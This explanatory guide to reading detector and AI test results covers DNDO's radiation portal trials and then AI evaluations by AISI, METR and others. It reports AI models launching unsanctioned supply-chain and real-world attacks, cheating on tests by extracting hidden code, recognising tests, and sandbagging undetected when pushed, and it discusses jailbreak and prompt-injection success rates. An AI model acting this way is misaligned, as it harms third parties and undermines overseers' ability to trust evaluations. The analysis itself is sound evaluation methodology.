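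DNDO took only a small step in this direction. Early in 2010 it paid for a five-week project in which the Naval Research Laboratory and the company SCA modelled the handheld detectors. They used different computer codes, and their results agreed with each other and with the physical tests. The National Research Council welcomed the work but complained that it left out the ASP and wasn't part of a larger plan. It also noted that such modelling needed no new tools or expertise, which makes DNDO's neglect of it hard to excuse. Still, a model that agrees with the tests on some arrangements may be wrong about untested ones, and the Academies' committee expected that no model could handle some of them. A reviewer who receives a report that combines physical tests with modelling should ask which results came from each.

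### When a flawed result is still useful

Suppose the standard requires a portal to identify masked uranium in 80% of runs, and the only known fault in the test is that the vendor rehearsed with the same materials. The score is then an upper bound on the portal's real performance. If the portal scores 60%, the official can refuse it without another test, because a fair test would probably have produced an even lower score. If it scores 95%, the real figure could still be above or below 80%, so the official can't approve the portal on that evidence.

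If a flaw in a test puts the machine at a disadvantage, the result is a lower bound on its performance, so a pass is convincing but a failure is not. Oxford made a similar argument about Phase 3, where DNDO had deliberately used some shielding beyond the government's requirements. He said that a miss there did not mean the ASP was defective, and that a success was a good sign. This reasoning is sound, but Aloise and Rhodes' office pointed out that DNDO had classed all the shielding in Phase 3 as "light" in its own test plan. A success could therefore show that the ASP exceeded a modest requirement, but it would be little evidence of how well the ASP could detect material shielded by a determined smuggler.

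A test result is uninformative when flaws in the test bias it in opposite directions by unknown amounts. If testers had left out the scientists' analysis and also held the handheld detector right beside the hidden source, nobody could tell whether the comparison favoured the ASP or the handheld. A result is also uninformative when the records are too poor to show which way the test was biased.

The main faults in the 2007 Nevada tests mostly favoured the ASP, so a poor result would have been a good reason not to buy it. But certification required evidence of at least a significant improvement, which these tests could not provide. The dispute over the handhelds was easier to resolve, because the two assumptions about unclear readings set upper and lower bounds on the answer. If an approver would make the same decision under either assumption, the dispute does not need to be settled. Otherwise,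 the approver needs to know how many unclear readings actually reach a scientist, which CBP can count at its own ports without more tests in Nevada.

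## Reading the numbers

A fair test can still have too few runs to support the claim drawn from it. An official who receives a percentage should first ask how many runs it is based on. Simple arithmetic is then often enough to check whether those runs support the claim.

### What a perfect score proves

A portal that finds hidden uranium in five runs out of five has a measured detection probability of 100%. Nobody expects it to find uranium every time, so the official needs to know how poor a portal could be and still get that score by luck. If the portal's true detection probability is *d*, and no run affects another, the chance of *n* detections in *n* runs is *d*ⁿ. A portal that finds the uranium only half the time has about a 3% chance of finding it in all five runs.

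Statisticians commonly rule out any value of *d* that would produce such a score less than 5% of the time. The lowest value left, called the one-sided 95% lower bound, satisfies *d*ⁿ = 0.05, so *d* = 0.05^(1/*n*). It is one-sided because the official only worries that the portal is worse than it looks. The 95% describes how reliable the method is across many portals, so an official who relied on such bounds would be wrong about at most one in 20 of them.

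| Runs, all successful | Lower bound on detection probability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 15 | 82% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

Higher bounds require many more runs. Showing 95% takes about twice as many runs as showing 90%, and showing 99% takes about five times as many as showing 95%. A single miss raises the number of runs needed to show 95% from 59 to 93. Lu (2020) explains how to calculate bounds of this kind in *Estimating Instrument Performance*, a NIST technical note.

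The formula also assumes that the runs are a fair sample of whatever the claim covers. If testers drive the same source past the portal 59 times in the same corner of the same container, they learn little about other arrangements. If the portal never misses, testers can use 60 runs to show a detection rate of at least 95% for one arrangement, or at least 55% for each of 12 arrangements tried five times.

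### The Phase 3 report

The GAO found that DNDO did between 1 and 10 runs per test in Phase 3 of its 2007 tests, compared with 15 to 60 in Phase 1, so that it could try more sources and more kinds of shielding. This was a sensible way to find faults, because if a portal twice fails to identify a source behind a particular steel plate, the engineers know where to look. The test plan accordingly stated that Phase 3 would not support a decision on full production.

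Oxford changed that position at a hearing in September 2007, when he told Congress that the Secretary could use the Phase 3 results along with others. DNDO had not yet written its report on those results. The finished report recommended that the Secretary consider its "relevant insights" but did not list them.

Much of the report compared the three companies' ASPs with one another, with PVT monitors and with handheld detectors. In one test of unshielded sources, DNDO wrote that the ASPs had identified the source between 34% and 50% of the time. The GAO pointed out that, with so few runs, the true figure could be anywhere from about 15% to about 85% for the machine that scored 50%, and from about 10% to 65% for the one that scored 34%. (Four successes in eight runs would give a range roughly as wide as the first.) The test had hardly narrowed the choice, because a portal that identifies 15%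 of sources is nearly useless and one that identifies 85% may be worth buying. DNDO acknowledged in its own report that even five successes in five runs showed only that a portal would succeed at least "about 60 percent" of the time, which is slightly more than the formula allows.

DNDO repeatedly called the three ASPs "statistically indistinguishable", but in a small test that is little evidence that they were equally good. Suppose one portal actually identifies a source 90% of the time and another 60%. If each gets five runs, a standard test for small samples will detect a significant difference only about one time in 18, and the rest of the time the tester could truthfully call the two portals statistically indistinguishable.

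Small samples also weakened a comparison that favoured the ASP. One company's ASP identified a certain type of source about 50% of the time and the handhelds about 10%, and DNDO called the handhelds' performance poor. But for three of the five types of source, the difference between ASPs and handhelds may have been due to chance. The auditors noted that this did not make the two equally good, because DNDO had done too few runs to tell.

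Another fault in the executive summary was its claim that the ASPs' detection limits were equal to or better than those of the PVT monitors, which DNDO based on tests with a single source material. More runs of the same test would not have corrected this, because the PVT monitors apparently did better with some other materials, and moving the same source to another part of the container changed how the machines compared.

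The Department of Homeland Security strongly disagreed with the criticism. It replied that DNDO had explained the small number of runs at the start of the report and that repeating the caveat throughout would have been tedious. It also argued that the Secretary had to consider all the data, because leaving some out would invite a charge of "cherry-picking".

Both replies have some merit. The report's graphs did show the ranges, and throwing away measurements is rarely wise. But a Secretary is more likely to read the executive summary than the graphs, and a writer can easily add "4 of 8 runs" after a percentage. On using all the data, the auditors answered that results do not all carry the same weight. A test with three runs can be included, provided that nobody gives it the same weight as one with 60. The GAO later recorded that neither Chertoff nor his successor, Janet Napolitano, used Phase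 3 to justify certification. DNDO's March 2009 report on the next round included a section on the limitations of the tests.

### When an average hides the result

The next round, in 2008, was considerably better. The vendors could not rehearse with the threat objects, and the plan kept the ASP contractors from helping to run the tests. DNDO also chose the shielding and masking to range from cases where both types of portal would always find the threat to cases where neither ever would, with several in between. The GAO concluded that these changes made the results credible within the limited range of cases DNDO had tested.

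There were still too few handheld measurements. An inspection with an ASP takes less time, so DNDO collected more than twice as many measurements with ASPs as with handhelds, and tried the ASPs on more sources. The extra ASP measurements could not make up for the shortage, because the uncertainty in a comparison depends mainly on the smaller sample. Only a particularly large difference between ASPs and handhelds would have shown up.

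In secondary inspection, the ASPs identified masked threats better than the handhelds did, but heavier shielding appeared to reduce their advantage. In primary inspection, the GAO told Congress, the ASPs outperformed the PVT monitors most clearly when shielding was near the light level assumed in the Department of Energy's guidance, and by less when it was lighter or heavier.

A single average would conceal this pattern. The actual detection rates are not public, so the figures below are invented:

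| Shielding | ASP detects | PVT monitor detects | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly below the guidance | 95% | 90% | 5 points |
| At the guidance | 80% | 40% | 40 points |
| Slightly above the guidance | 15% | 10% | 5 points |
| Average | 63% | 47% | 17 points |

The ASP's advantage averages 17 points, but it isn't 17 points at any of the three levels. The average also depends on how the testers divided their runs. If they had done 80% of them at the guidance level and 10% at each of the others, the same two machines would have averaged 33 points apart. Against a smuggler who adds a little more metal, the ASP is only 5 points better than the old monitor.

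We would expect this pattern from two detectors of slightly different sensitivity. Each detects nearly everything behind thin shielding and almost nothing behind thick shielding, with a steep drop in between. If the ASP's drop begins at a slightly greater thickness, the gap between the detectors will look enormous at that thickness and tiny elsewhere. An official would learn more from how much extra metal a smuggler needs to defeat the ASP. If the answer is a few millimetres, the 40-point gap matters much less than it seems to.

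### Three attempts in ten, then six

Tests of AI models often have as few runs as Phase 3 did. In April 2026 UK AISI published a test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a corporate network. The attack has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that it would take a human 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that the model finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and that no earlier model had finished it. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reported that a newer version of the same model finished it in 6 of 10.

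The success rate had doubled, but that may have been luck. If the results of all 20 attempts were written on slips of paper, nine marked "success" and 11 "failure", then shuffled and dealt into two piles of ten, the successes would split at least as unevenly as three and six about 37% of the time. Fisher's exact test calculates this probability, called the two-sided p-value, as 0.37. Researchers usually call a difference significant only if the p-value is below 0.05. With 3 successes for the earlier version, the later one would have needed 9 out of 10 to meet that standard. The same rates of 30% and 60% would also have been significant if AISI had made 30 attempts with each version.

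So these 20 attempts do not establish whether the newer version is better at the exercise. In AISI's tests, the newer version was also the first model to finish a second simulated attack, "Cooling Tower", which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. That makes a real improvement more plausible. Comparisons between companies' models need the same caution. GPT-5.5, a rival model from OpenAI, finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts, so this exercise cannot separate it from the newer Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* notes that some sceptics consider the two models to be on a par across a range of cyber benchmarks.

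A tester can learn more from ten expensive attempts by recording how far each one went. The earlier Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps on average and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. Those averages are more informative than a count of 3 successes against none. But the fair sample size is still ten attempts, not 320 steps, because the steps within an attempt aren't independent. A model that gets stuck early may never reach the later steps, so one piece of bad luck can make it miss half the exercise.

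Repeating a task does not test a model on new tasks, just as repeated runs with one container in Nevada did not test new arrangements. In AISI's separate set of shorter exercises, only six would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. AISI warned that a larger set might have included long tasks that were harder or easier for models.

### Possible and rare

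The dispute over whether 6 is really more than 3 matters less if the official only wants to know whether the model can carry out such an attack. Three successes show that it can, and one would have been enough if the logs showed that the model had carried out the attack itself. AISI accordingly wrote that the model was "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended networks to which an attacker already had access. The simulated network had no active defenders and setting off alerts carried no penalty, so the test did not show whether the attack would work on a well-defended company.

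The exact success rate may hardly matter if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, ten independent attempts give a 97% chance of at least one success. The rate matters more if a failed attempt alerts the victim.

Failures prove much less. If a model fails ten times out of ten, the table's formula, applied in reverse, shows only that its chance of success is probably below 26%. A tester needs many trials to show that something is rare, and the rarer it is claimed to be, the more trials are needed. For runs with no failures, the highest plausible failure rate is roughly three divided by the number of runs. A developer who wants to show that its safeguards fail less than once in 1,000 attempts therefore needs about 3,000 attempts without a failure, and about three million to show that they fail less than once in a million. Even then, the result covers only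 attempts like those in the test, and a determined user will look for a different kind.

Reliability claims have the same problem. The Department of Homeland Security's research arm planned to run ASPs at one seaport for 21 days, or 504 hours, to demonstrate that they averaged at least 1,000 hours between failures. If breakdowns happen at random and at a steady rate, one portal running the whole time without a fault would demonstrate, with 95% confidence, an average of at least only about 170 hours. Demonstrating 1,000 hours would take six faultless portals. The GAO added that the trial would not show how reliable the machines were over a longer period.

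The same ten runs can therefore be enough for one decision and far too few for another. An official who fears that a model can break into networks may act on three successful attempts, but a company can't reassure that official with ten failed ones.

### Many alarms, few threats

The false alarm rate is misleading in a different way, which more test runs do not fix. When threats are rare, most alarms can be false even if the rate is low. Suppose a port screens one million containers a year, ten of which hold smuggled uranium, using portals with a detection probability of 90% and a false alarm rate of 1%. The portals flag nine of the ten dangerous containers and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one alarm in 1,000 is real. Even if engineers cut the false alarm rate tenfold, to 0.1%, the port still has about 1,000 false alarms a year, and about one alarm in 110 is real. Raising the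 detection probability to 100% adds only one real alarm a year.

Ten smuggled loads a year at one port is surely a large overestimate, and with fewer real loads, false alarms would make up an even larger share of all alarms. The House Committee on Science and Technology put the number of containers entering the United States at more than 23 million a year. At a false alarm rate of 1%, screening them all would lead to about 230,000 needless inspections. Los Angeles and Long Beach handled more than five million containers in fiscal year 2006, or about 14,000 a day. The 600 innocent alarms that officers reported there on the worst days were about 4% of that daily traffic.

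An officer at such a port can work a whole career without a real threat setting off the alarm. The officer may naturally expect the next alarm to be tiles again and inspect the cargo less carefully. Fewer false alarms may therefore improve security as well as save time, although a portal test won't measure that effect.

Accuracy is also a poor measure because so few containers hold uranium. A portal that is switched off never raises an alarm, so it is right about 999,990 of the million containers in the example, an accuracy of 99.999%, but it misses all the uranium. A vendor who quotes accuracy should also report the detection probability and the false alarm rate.

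Trials at ports can measure a portal's false alarms but not how often it detects real threats, because real threats are so rare. A busy port handles thousands of harmless containers a day, so CBP's 2009 trial of one company's ASP revealed its excess alarms within two weeks. Almost certainly, no smuggled uranium passed through in that time. If an agency reports that its portals have never missed a bomb in years of service, the official should ask how many bombs have gone through them. Only staged tests with real material can show how often a portal detects it, and each run of those tests is slow, expensive and easy to dispute.

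## How tests of AI models produce disputed results

A test of a radiation portal only has to measure how well it does one job, while a government test of an AI model can measure three separate things. A capability test measures what the model can do when someone makes it try, such as break into a company's network. A propensity test measures what the model does unprompted, such as whether it attacks a computer unrelated to its task. A safeguard test measures how well refusals and filters stop a user who wants dangerous help.

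A model can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. A model that can carry out a cyber-attack may never start one unprompted, and its filters may still be easy to get round. OpenAI drew a similar distinction for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. It wrote that its protections had to stop malicious people from using the model for attacks and stop the model from acting without authorisation.

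The tests also need different set-ups. Testers switch the safeguards off to measure capability, because a refusal would hide what the model can do, but leave them on to test whether they work. Anyone who misses this difference will mistake a capability result for a description of the product on sale.

UK AISI's test on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences, measured what AI models can do with their safeguards switched off, but it is easy to misread as a test of the released products. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the network in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* gives the newest model's score as 12 out of 12, which suggests a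 true success rate of at least 78% on that network. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports OpenAI's reply that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the released model had stricter protections. That reply is relevant to what a criminal could do with the public product, but it does not change the finding about what the tested model could do without safeguards.

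AISI also listed faults in its own set-up. A configuration error let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones, and AISI had turned off a Windows security feature that worked badly in the simulation. Both made the attack easier, as did the absence of human defenders. But AISI thought that better tools, a bigger budget or a human guiding the model could have improved the results, and it described the results as showing the models' minimum capabilities. That is true for the network AISI built, but not necessarily for the harder one it meant to build. The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is more reliable, because that older model presumably faced the same easier conditions and still failed.

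### A weak score may reflect a weak test

Elicitation is a tester's use of tools, prompts and computing time to bring out what a model can do. A language model on its own only produces text, so to make it act, a tester connects it to a program, usually called a harness. The harness shows the model the current situation, carries out its commands and determines how much of its earlier work it can still see. The test score therefore measures how the model and the harness perform together.

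On the day of its release, GPT-6 Astra got two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% with the benchmark's Standard harness and 99.9% with a Provider Adapter harness. In the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses long histories so that the model can reuse earlier work.

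OpenAI had complained about the plainer set-up in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness threw away GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew past 175,000 characters. When OpenAI changed both settings to match its own products, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

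Memory affected Astra's score more than time spent thinking did. With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even at the lowest reasoning setting, far above its score with the Standard harness at the highest setting. The Provider Adapter run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

Both scores are correct. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare different companies' models on equal terms, and the Provider Adapter to show how a model performs with the features its developer built for it. Comparing a score from one with a score from the other is a mistake. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, set Astra's 99.9% from the Provider Adapter beside the older GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness, which is still a very large improvement.

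An official who wants to rank suppliers needs to test all their models with the same harness. If the official is worried about misuse, the test should use the strongest set-up that a likely attacker could put together, which surely includes features the developer ships in its own products. A plain harness would give only a lower bound on the danger, so a low score would offer little reassurance.

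Time and computing power limit elicitation too. The AI Security Institute found that raising the cap on computing power changed the capability it measured, the difficulty of the tasks models could solve and how fast the best models seemed to be improving. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the Institute and Apollo, another outside tester, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and warn that short deadlines and limited access lead testers to miss dangerous capabilities. A released model's guardrails can also hide its capabilities from testers who can use only that version.

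A reviewer can ask for the score at several testing budgets. If the score was still rising when the tester stopped, the budget probably determined the result. If it had levelled off, a low score is better evidence of a real limit, at least with the tools used. But a critic can always say that a little more effort would have found something, so the standard has to specify in advance how much money, time and skill an attacker is assumed to have.

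### Three time horizons for one model

A tester can also get several answers from a single set of runs. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, tried to measure the "50% time horizon" of GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. METR got three estimates, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated:

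| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

METR counts a run as cheating when the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Such a run doesn't show whether the model could have solved the task without cheating. Scoring the run as a failure assumes the model couldn't, which may understate its ability, but scoring it as a success gives the model credit for work it didn't do.

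Leaving the runs out removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. The upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. METR considered none of the three figures robust, and it regards 270 hours as far beyond what its tasks can measure reliably.

METR nevertheless judged that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The judgement may well be right, but an official who relies on it is relying mostly on the trend and those scores, and should check them instead of arguing over whether the figure is 11 hours or 71.

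Cheating is common enough that every tester needs a rule for it. AISI found it in all of its cyber capability tests. The Decoder reports rates for five models, from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, counting only the cheating AISI detected. METR adds that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so a rate from one test may not apply to another.

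A run in which a model breaks the rules of a test can count against its capability score and also be evidence of propensity, because the model may break an employer's rules too. A tester who deletes the run discards that evidence. A report should give the score under each way of treating such runs, and the number of runs affected. If the approver would make the same decision whether the score is 11 hours or 270, they don't need to resolve the scoring dispute first.

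### Seen answers and broken marking

Contamination, the presence of test items in a model's training data, resembles the ASP vendors' rehearsals in Nevada. Suppose a benchmark has 100 problems and 40 of them were in the training data. If the model gets all 40 of those right through memorization and solves half of the other 60, it scores 70%, although its success rate on new problems is 50%. Developers train models on large amounts of text from the internet, where many benchmarks are public, so contamination can be accidental.

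Faulty marking can raise or lower a score. If the program that marks the answers rejects correct solutions to ten of the 100 problems, even a perfect model scores 90%. If it accepts incorrect solutions, a useless model can score well. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) describes a study of ten popular benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps. The study found faulty tasks in seven of the benchmarks and faulty scoring in seven. In one case, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of airline booking tasks, presumably because the correct outcome was to leave the booking unchanged.

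Many testers also use one AI model to mark another's answers, and the same study found that such markers made arithmetic errors. A tester can check a marker by having people grade a sample of the same answers and measuring how much more often the two agree than they would by chance. In Caban's survey of 55 papers on testing agents, 26 reported no such statistic. He chose the papers to cover known kinds of failure, so the share in the whole field may differ.

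Developers also make such errors in their own tests. According to the change log in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI revised Astra's scores on HealthBench, a set of health evaluations, nineteen days after releasing the model because it had set up the earlier runs incorrectly. An official who had copied the original scores into a decision memo would have had to notice the correction to know that they had changed.

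These faults can largely cancel out, so a plausible score is not evidence that the test is sound. A reviewer with access to the test can run the do-nothing agent, have specialists check some of the passes and failures, and compare scores on public problems with scores on problems the tester has kept private. A much lower score on the private problems suggests contamination, provided the two sets are about equally hard. Contamination matters less when the test is meant to rule out a dangerous skill, because a model that fails even with some answers in its training data probably lacks the skill.

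### What the Astra simulation measured

On 28 September 2026 AISI published the results of a propensity test, which looked at whether pre-release Astra would carry out supply-chain attacks in simulations without being asked to. In a supply-chain attack, an attacker plants malicious code in software that other people then install. AISI had switched off the classifiers, OpenAI's filters for harmful cyber activity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none.

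If both models had the same number of runs, the smallest number that fits the first two percentages is 48 each, with 14 attacks by one model and three by the other. Chance alone would produce so large a gap less than 1% of the time. The difference is therefore probably real, but it may partly reflect ability as well as inclination, because a weaker model that started an attack and failed to finish it would count as having completed none. But AISI also found that Astra carried out a wider range of unsanctioned attack activity at a higher rate than the older models.

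Unclear instructions explain some of the behaviour, but not all of it. Astra often asked for permission, and it sometimes treated the automated reply, which told it to use its best judgement, as approval. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. AISI then rewrote the instructions to state that only certain local systems were in scope, but Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated outside target.

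The 29.2% rate at which Astra attacked other people's software comes from simulations that AISI built to look for this failure. Few users give a model similar work, so the rate doesn't show how often the released product would do this. The released product also has filters designed to block such attacks. AISI's test did not measure how well they work, so it can't settle whether they would have stopped the attacks. It does show that without the filters the model sometimes attacks other people's software unprompted. The product's safety in such situations therefore depends heavily on the filters, and an approver should ask for a test of them.

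OpenAI's own tests seem to show the opposite. Its system card describes Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Both findings can be true, because a model may behave better across ordinary coding work and worse in the unusual situations that AISI staged, just as one portal can outperform another on average cargo but do worse at detecting masked uranium. Six days after release, OpenAI added a statement to the card that observing no failures does not establish reliability in every setting.

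The AI Security Institute (AISI) had already come across this kind of behaviour by accident. To measure capability, it ran one cyber challenge 122 times across several models, with classifiers off and live internet access. It reported that an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions AISI counted, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. OpenAI noted that the instructions listed the networks the agents could attack but did not explain how they could use the open internet.

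An OpenAI spokesperson told Scientific American that the test conditions "do not reflect ordinary use". That is a good reason not to apply AISI's rates to ordinary users, but a weaker reason to ignore the behaviour, because customers also give vague instructions and a rare failure can still do serious damage.

### Testing the safeguards

Safeguards come in layers, and a test may cover only one. OpenAI ran the jailbreak tests in Astra's system card on the model alone, without the filters that protect the released product. The product should therefore be harder to misuse than the results suggest, but the tests don't measure how much harder. The jailbreak dispute of June 2026 was also about safeguards.

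High percentages can mislead because an attacker can try many times. In one of OpenAI's tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks that placed malicious instructions in other material it was reading, up from 96.23% for earlier technology. If each attack has an independent 0.21% chance of success, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI used a stricter measure in some of its jailbreak tests, where the model passes only if it withstands every attempt in a series. Officials should ask for results in that form, with as many attempts as a real attacker could make.

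### CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models

CAISI says that America's AI Action Plan directs it to publish evaluations of frontier models from China. One of these compared three DeepSeek models with four American models on 19 tests, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the DeepSeek models lagged in performance, cost, security and adoption. Only some of these measures concern safety, since a model's price and popularity do not show whether it is secure.

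CAISI then evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in November 2025. It was the most capable Chinese model at its release but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. In 2026 CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the leading American models. CAISI based this estimate on nine benchmarks in cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

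The eight-month figure warrants caution, partly because only two of the nine benchmarks were held out, meaning that developers could not have trained on them. These were a private set of puzzles and a software test that CAISI had built. If models had seen answers to the other seven during training, the gap could look larger or smaller than it is, depending on whose models had seen more. The two held-out tests are a partial safeguard, since readers can compare the gap on those tests with the overall figure.

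The estimate also depends on the mix of subjects tested. AISI found that on cyber tasks alone, DeepSeek V4-Pro and another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. That doesn't contradict CAISI, but an official worried about cyber-attacks should use the cyber figure. Cost also varied by benchmark, with DeepSeek V4 costing from 53% less to 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini, the most cost-competitive American model in the comparison. DeepSeek V4 was more cost-efficient on five of the seven benchmarks.

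Safeguards are also an issue in CAISI and AISI's joint assessment of Moonshot's later model, Kimi K3. The assessment found that Kimi K3 trailed the leading American models in cyber capability. CAISI disclosed that the agencies had tested the American models with system-level safeguards disabled, although the public versions have them on. One could object that this compares Kimi K3 with versions the public can't buy. The agencies say that refusals would have hidden the models' maximum capability, which they wanted to measure.

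That is a sound answer for a study of which country's developers are ahead, but it leaves open which model is more useful to a criminal. If the American filters work, someone attacking a network may get more help from a weaker model with fewer restrictions. The agencies also called the evaluation preliminary, and they could run only some of their cyber tests because of how Kimi K3 was hosted.

### When a model recognises the test

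Some AI models can tell, at least sometimes, that they are being tested and may then behave differently, whereas a radiation portal monitor responds to a test source exactly as it would to a smuggler's. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its test environment. In an AISI experiment published in April 2026, an AI agent confined to a closed test system worked out the institute's name and the identity of a human operator, despite the researchers' initial countermeasures.

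If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, more runs cannot make a reassuring result more reliable. Suppose a model behaves well in all of 500 runs. By the usual calculation, its failure rate is probably below 0.6%, but only in situations like those in the test. If the model recognised every run as a test and behaved better as a result, 5,000 more runs would provide no more evidence about its behaviour in real use. In a capability test, the worry is that the model deliberately does badly. OpenAI found that Astra could do this undetected when researchers pushed it to evade monitoring, but this is not evidence that the model does so unprompted.

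A model that recognizes a test can also appear more dangerous than it is, because it may attack more freely when it believes its targets are fictional. AISI named this kind of awareness as the main limitation of its Astra simulations. In the earlier incident the targets were real, but Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that researchers were unsure when the agents understood this, though the timing made little difference to the people attacked.

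METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's visible cheating somewhat reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. If future models misbehave much less, METR may become more worried, because those models might have learned to avoid detection. This reasoning is sensible, but on its own it means that no result could count in a developer's favour.

The solution is to look for evidence that doesn't depend on fooling the model. Charnock and colleagues argue that access to a model's written reasoning can help testers tell real inability from apparent underperformance. However, OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in that reasoning, so finding none is weaker evidence than it would be for Sol. Monitoring real use may help more. OpenAI had already found incidents by monitoring how its own staff used its models, and it shared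 them with METR. An approver can ask for those monitoring records alongside the test scores and check whether the model behaves as well in real use as it did in the test.

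## Checking who ran the test and what was published

Most of the checks described so far require documents that the tester holds, such as calibration logs, run counts and records of what an AI model did. A tester who wants the technology approved has a reason to hand over only the favorable ones. Even a tester willing to release them all may need permission from someone who wants to withhold some.

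An official can learn most of what matters about a tester by asking:

- who pays for the testing
- who can dismiss the head of the testing body
- who chose the test cases
- who may edit the report or hold it back
- who else can see the raw data
- whether the test's limits appear beside the results

Few testers do well on every point, and one weakness need not discredit a tester's results. Suppose a minister can sack the head of a government laboratory, but the laboratory publishes every result on a fixed date. The minister can punish the head for an unwelcome result but can't hide it. If the minister also decides what the laboratory publishes, outsiders may never learn about an unwelcome result.

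Bad answers don't prove a result wrong, but they suggest which way it is likely to err. If an office that wants to buy a portal reports that the portal missed the uranium, the official can be fairly confident that it did. A report of success from the same office needs more checking.

### DNDO's three jobs

DNDO's official duties gave it a conflict of interest. According to the GAO, DNDO had lead responsibility for both developing and testing radiation detectors, and in March 2008 Oxford told Congress that DNDO also had to make sure the detectors were properly deployed. DNDO chose the threat objects, scored the runs and wrote the test reports for the Secretary.

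*Opening Statement of George E. Thompson* (Thompson, 2008) describes how the Independent Review Team worked after it began in the late summer of 2007. Thompson, the chair, came from the Homeland Security Institute, a research centre that the department sponsored, so the department was in effect paying for a review of its own office. But the department's Under Secretary for Management, not DNDO, set the questions, and the team could add other observations. The team included physicists from the national laboratories, and three veterans of military testing and procurement reviewed the draft. Everyone with access to the work signed a conflict-of-interest agreement.

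DNDO and CBP had the interim report for almost three months before they sent a written response, which gave them time to press for a softer version. The team dealt with this risk by printing the agencies' response in the final report and explaining which changes it had made and why. This seems better than refusing comments, because the people who ran a test often spot mistakes in a review of it.

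The team's main handicap was that it depended largely on what DNDO had chosen to measure. It examined more than 120 documents and visited four ports, but it ran no tests of its own.

### "Biased" and "not ideal"

Aloise and Rhodes had accused DNDO of using "biased test methods". The review team called the procedures "not ideal" but found no bias in the results. This finding does not contradict the accusation, which was about the methods rather than the results.

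If a teacher lets a class practise on the questions that will appear in the final exam, the marks will overstate what the class knows, even if nobody cheats during the exam and the teacher adds up the marks correctly. The GAO objected to this kind of practice before the test. The review team reported on the test itself, finding that the settings were locked and the results unaltered. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Radiation Portal Monitor Tests Scored in Secret DHS-Sponsored Review* (2008) pointed out that the GAO had never claimed otherwise.

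DNDO's special tests were too weak to measure how much the rehearsals had helped the ASP, so "no evidence of bias" meant only that nobody knew how large the vendors' advantage was.

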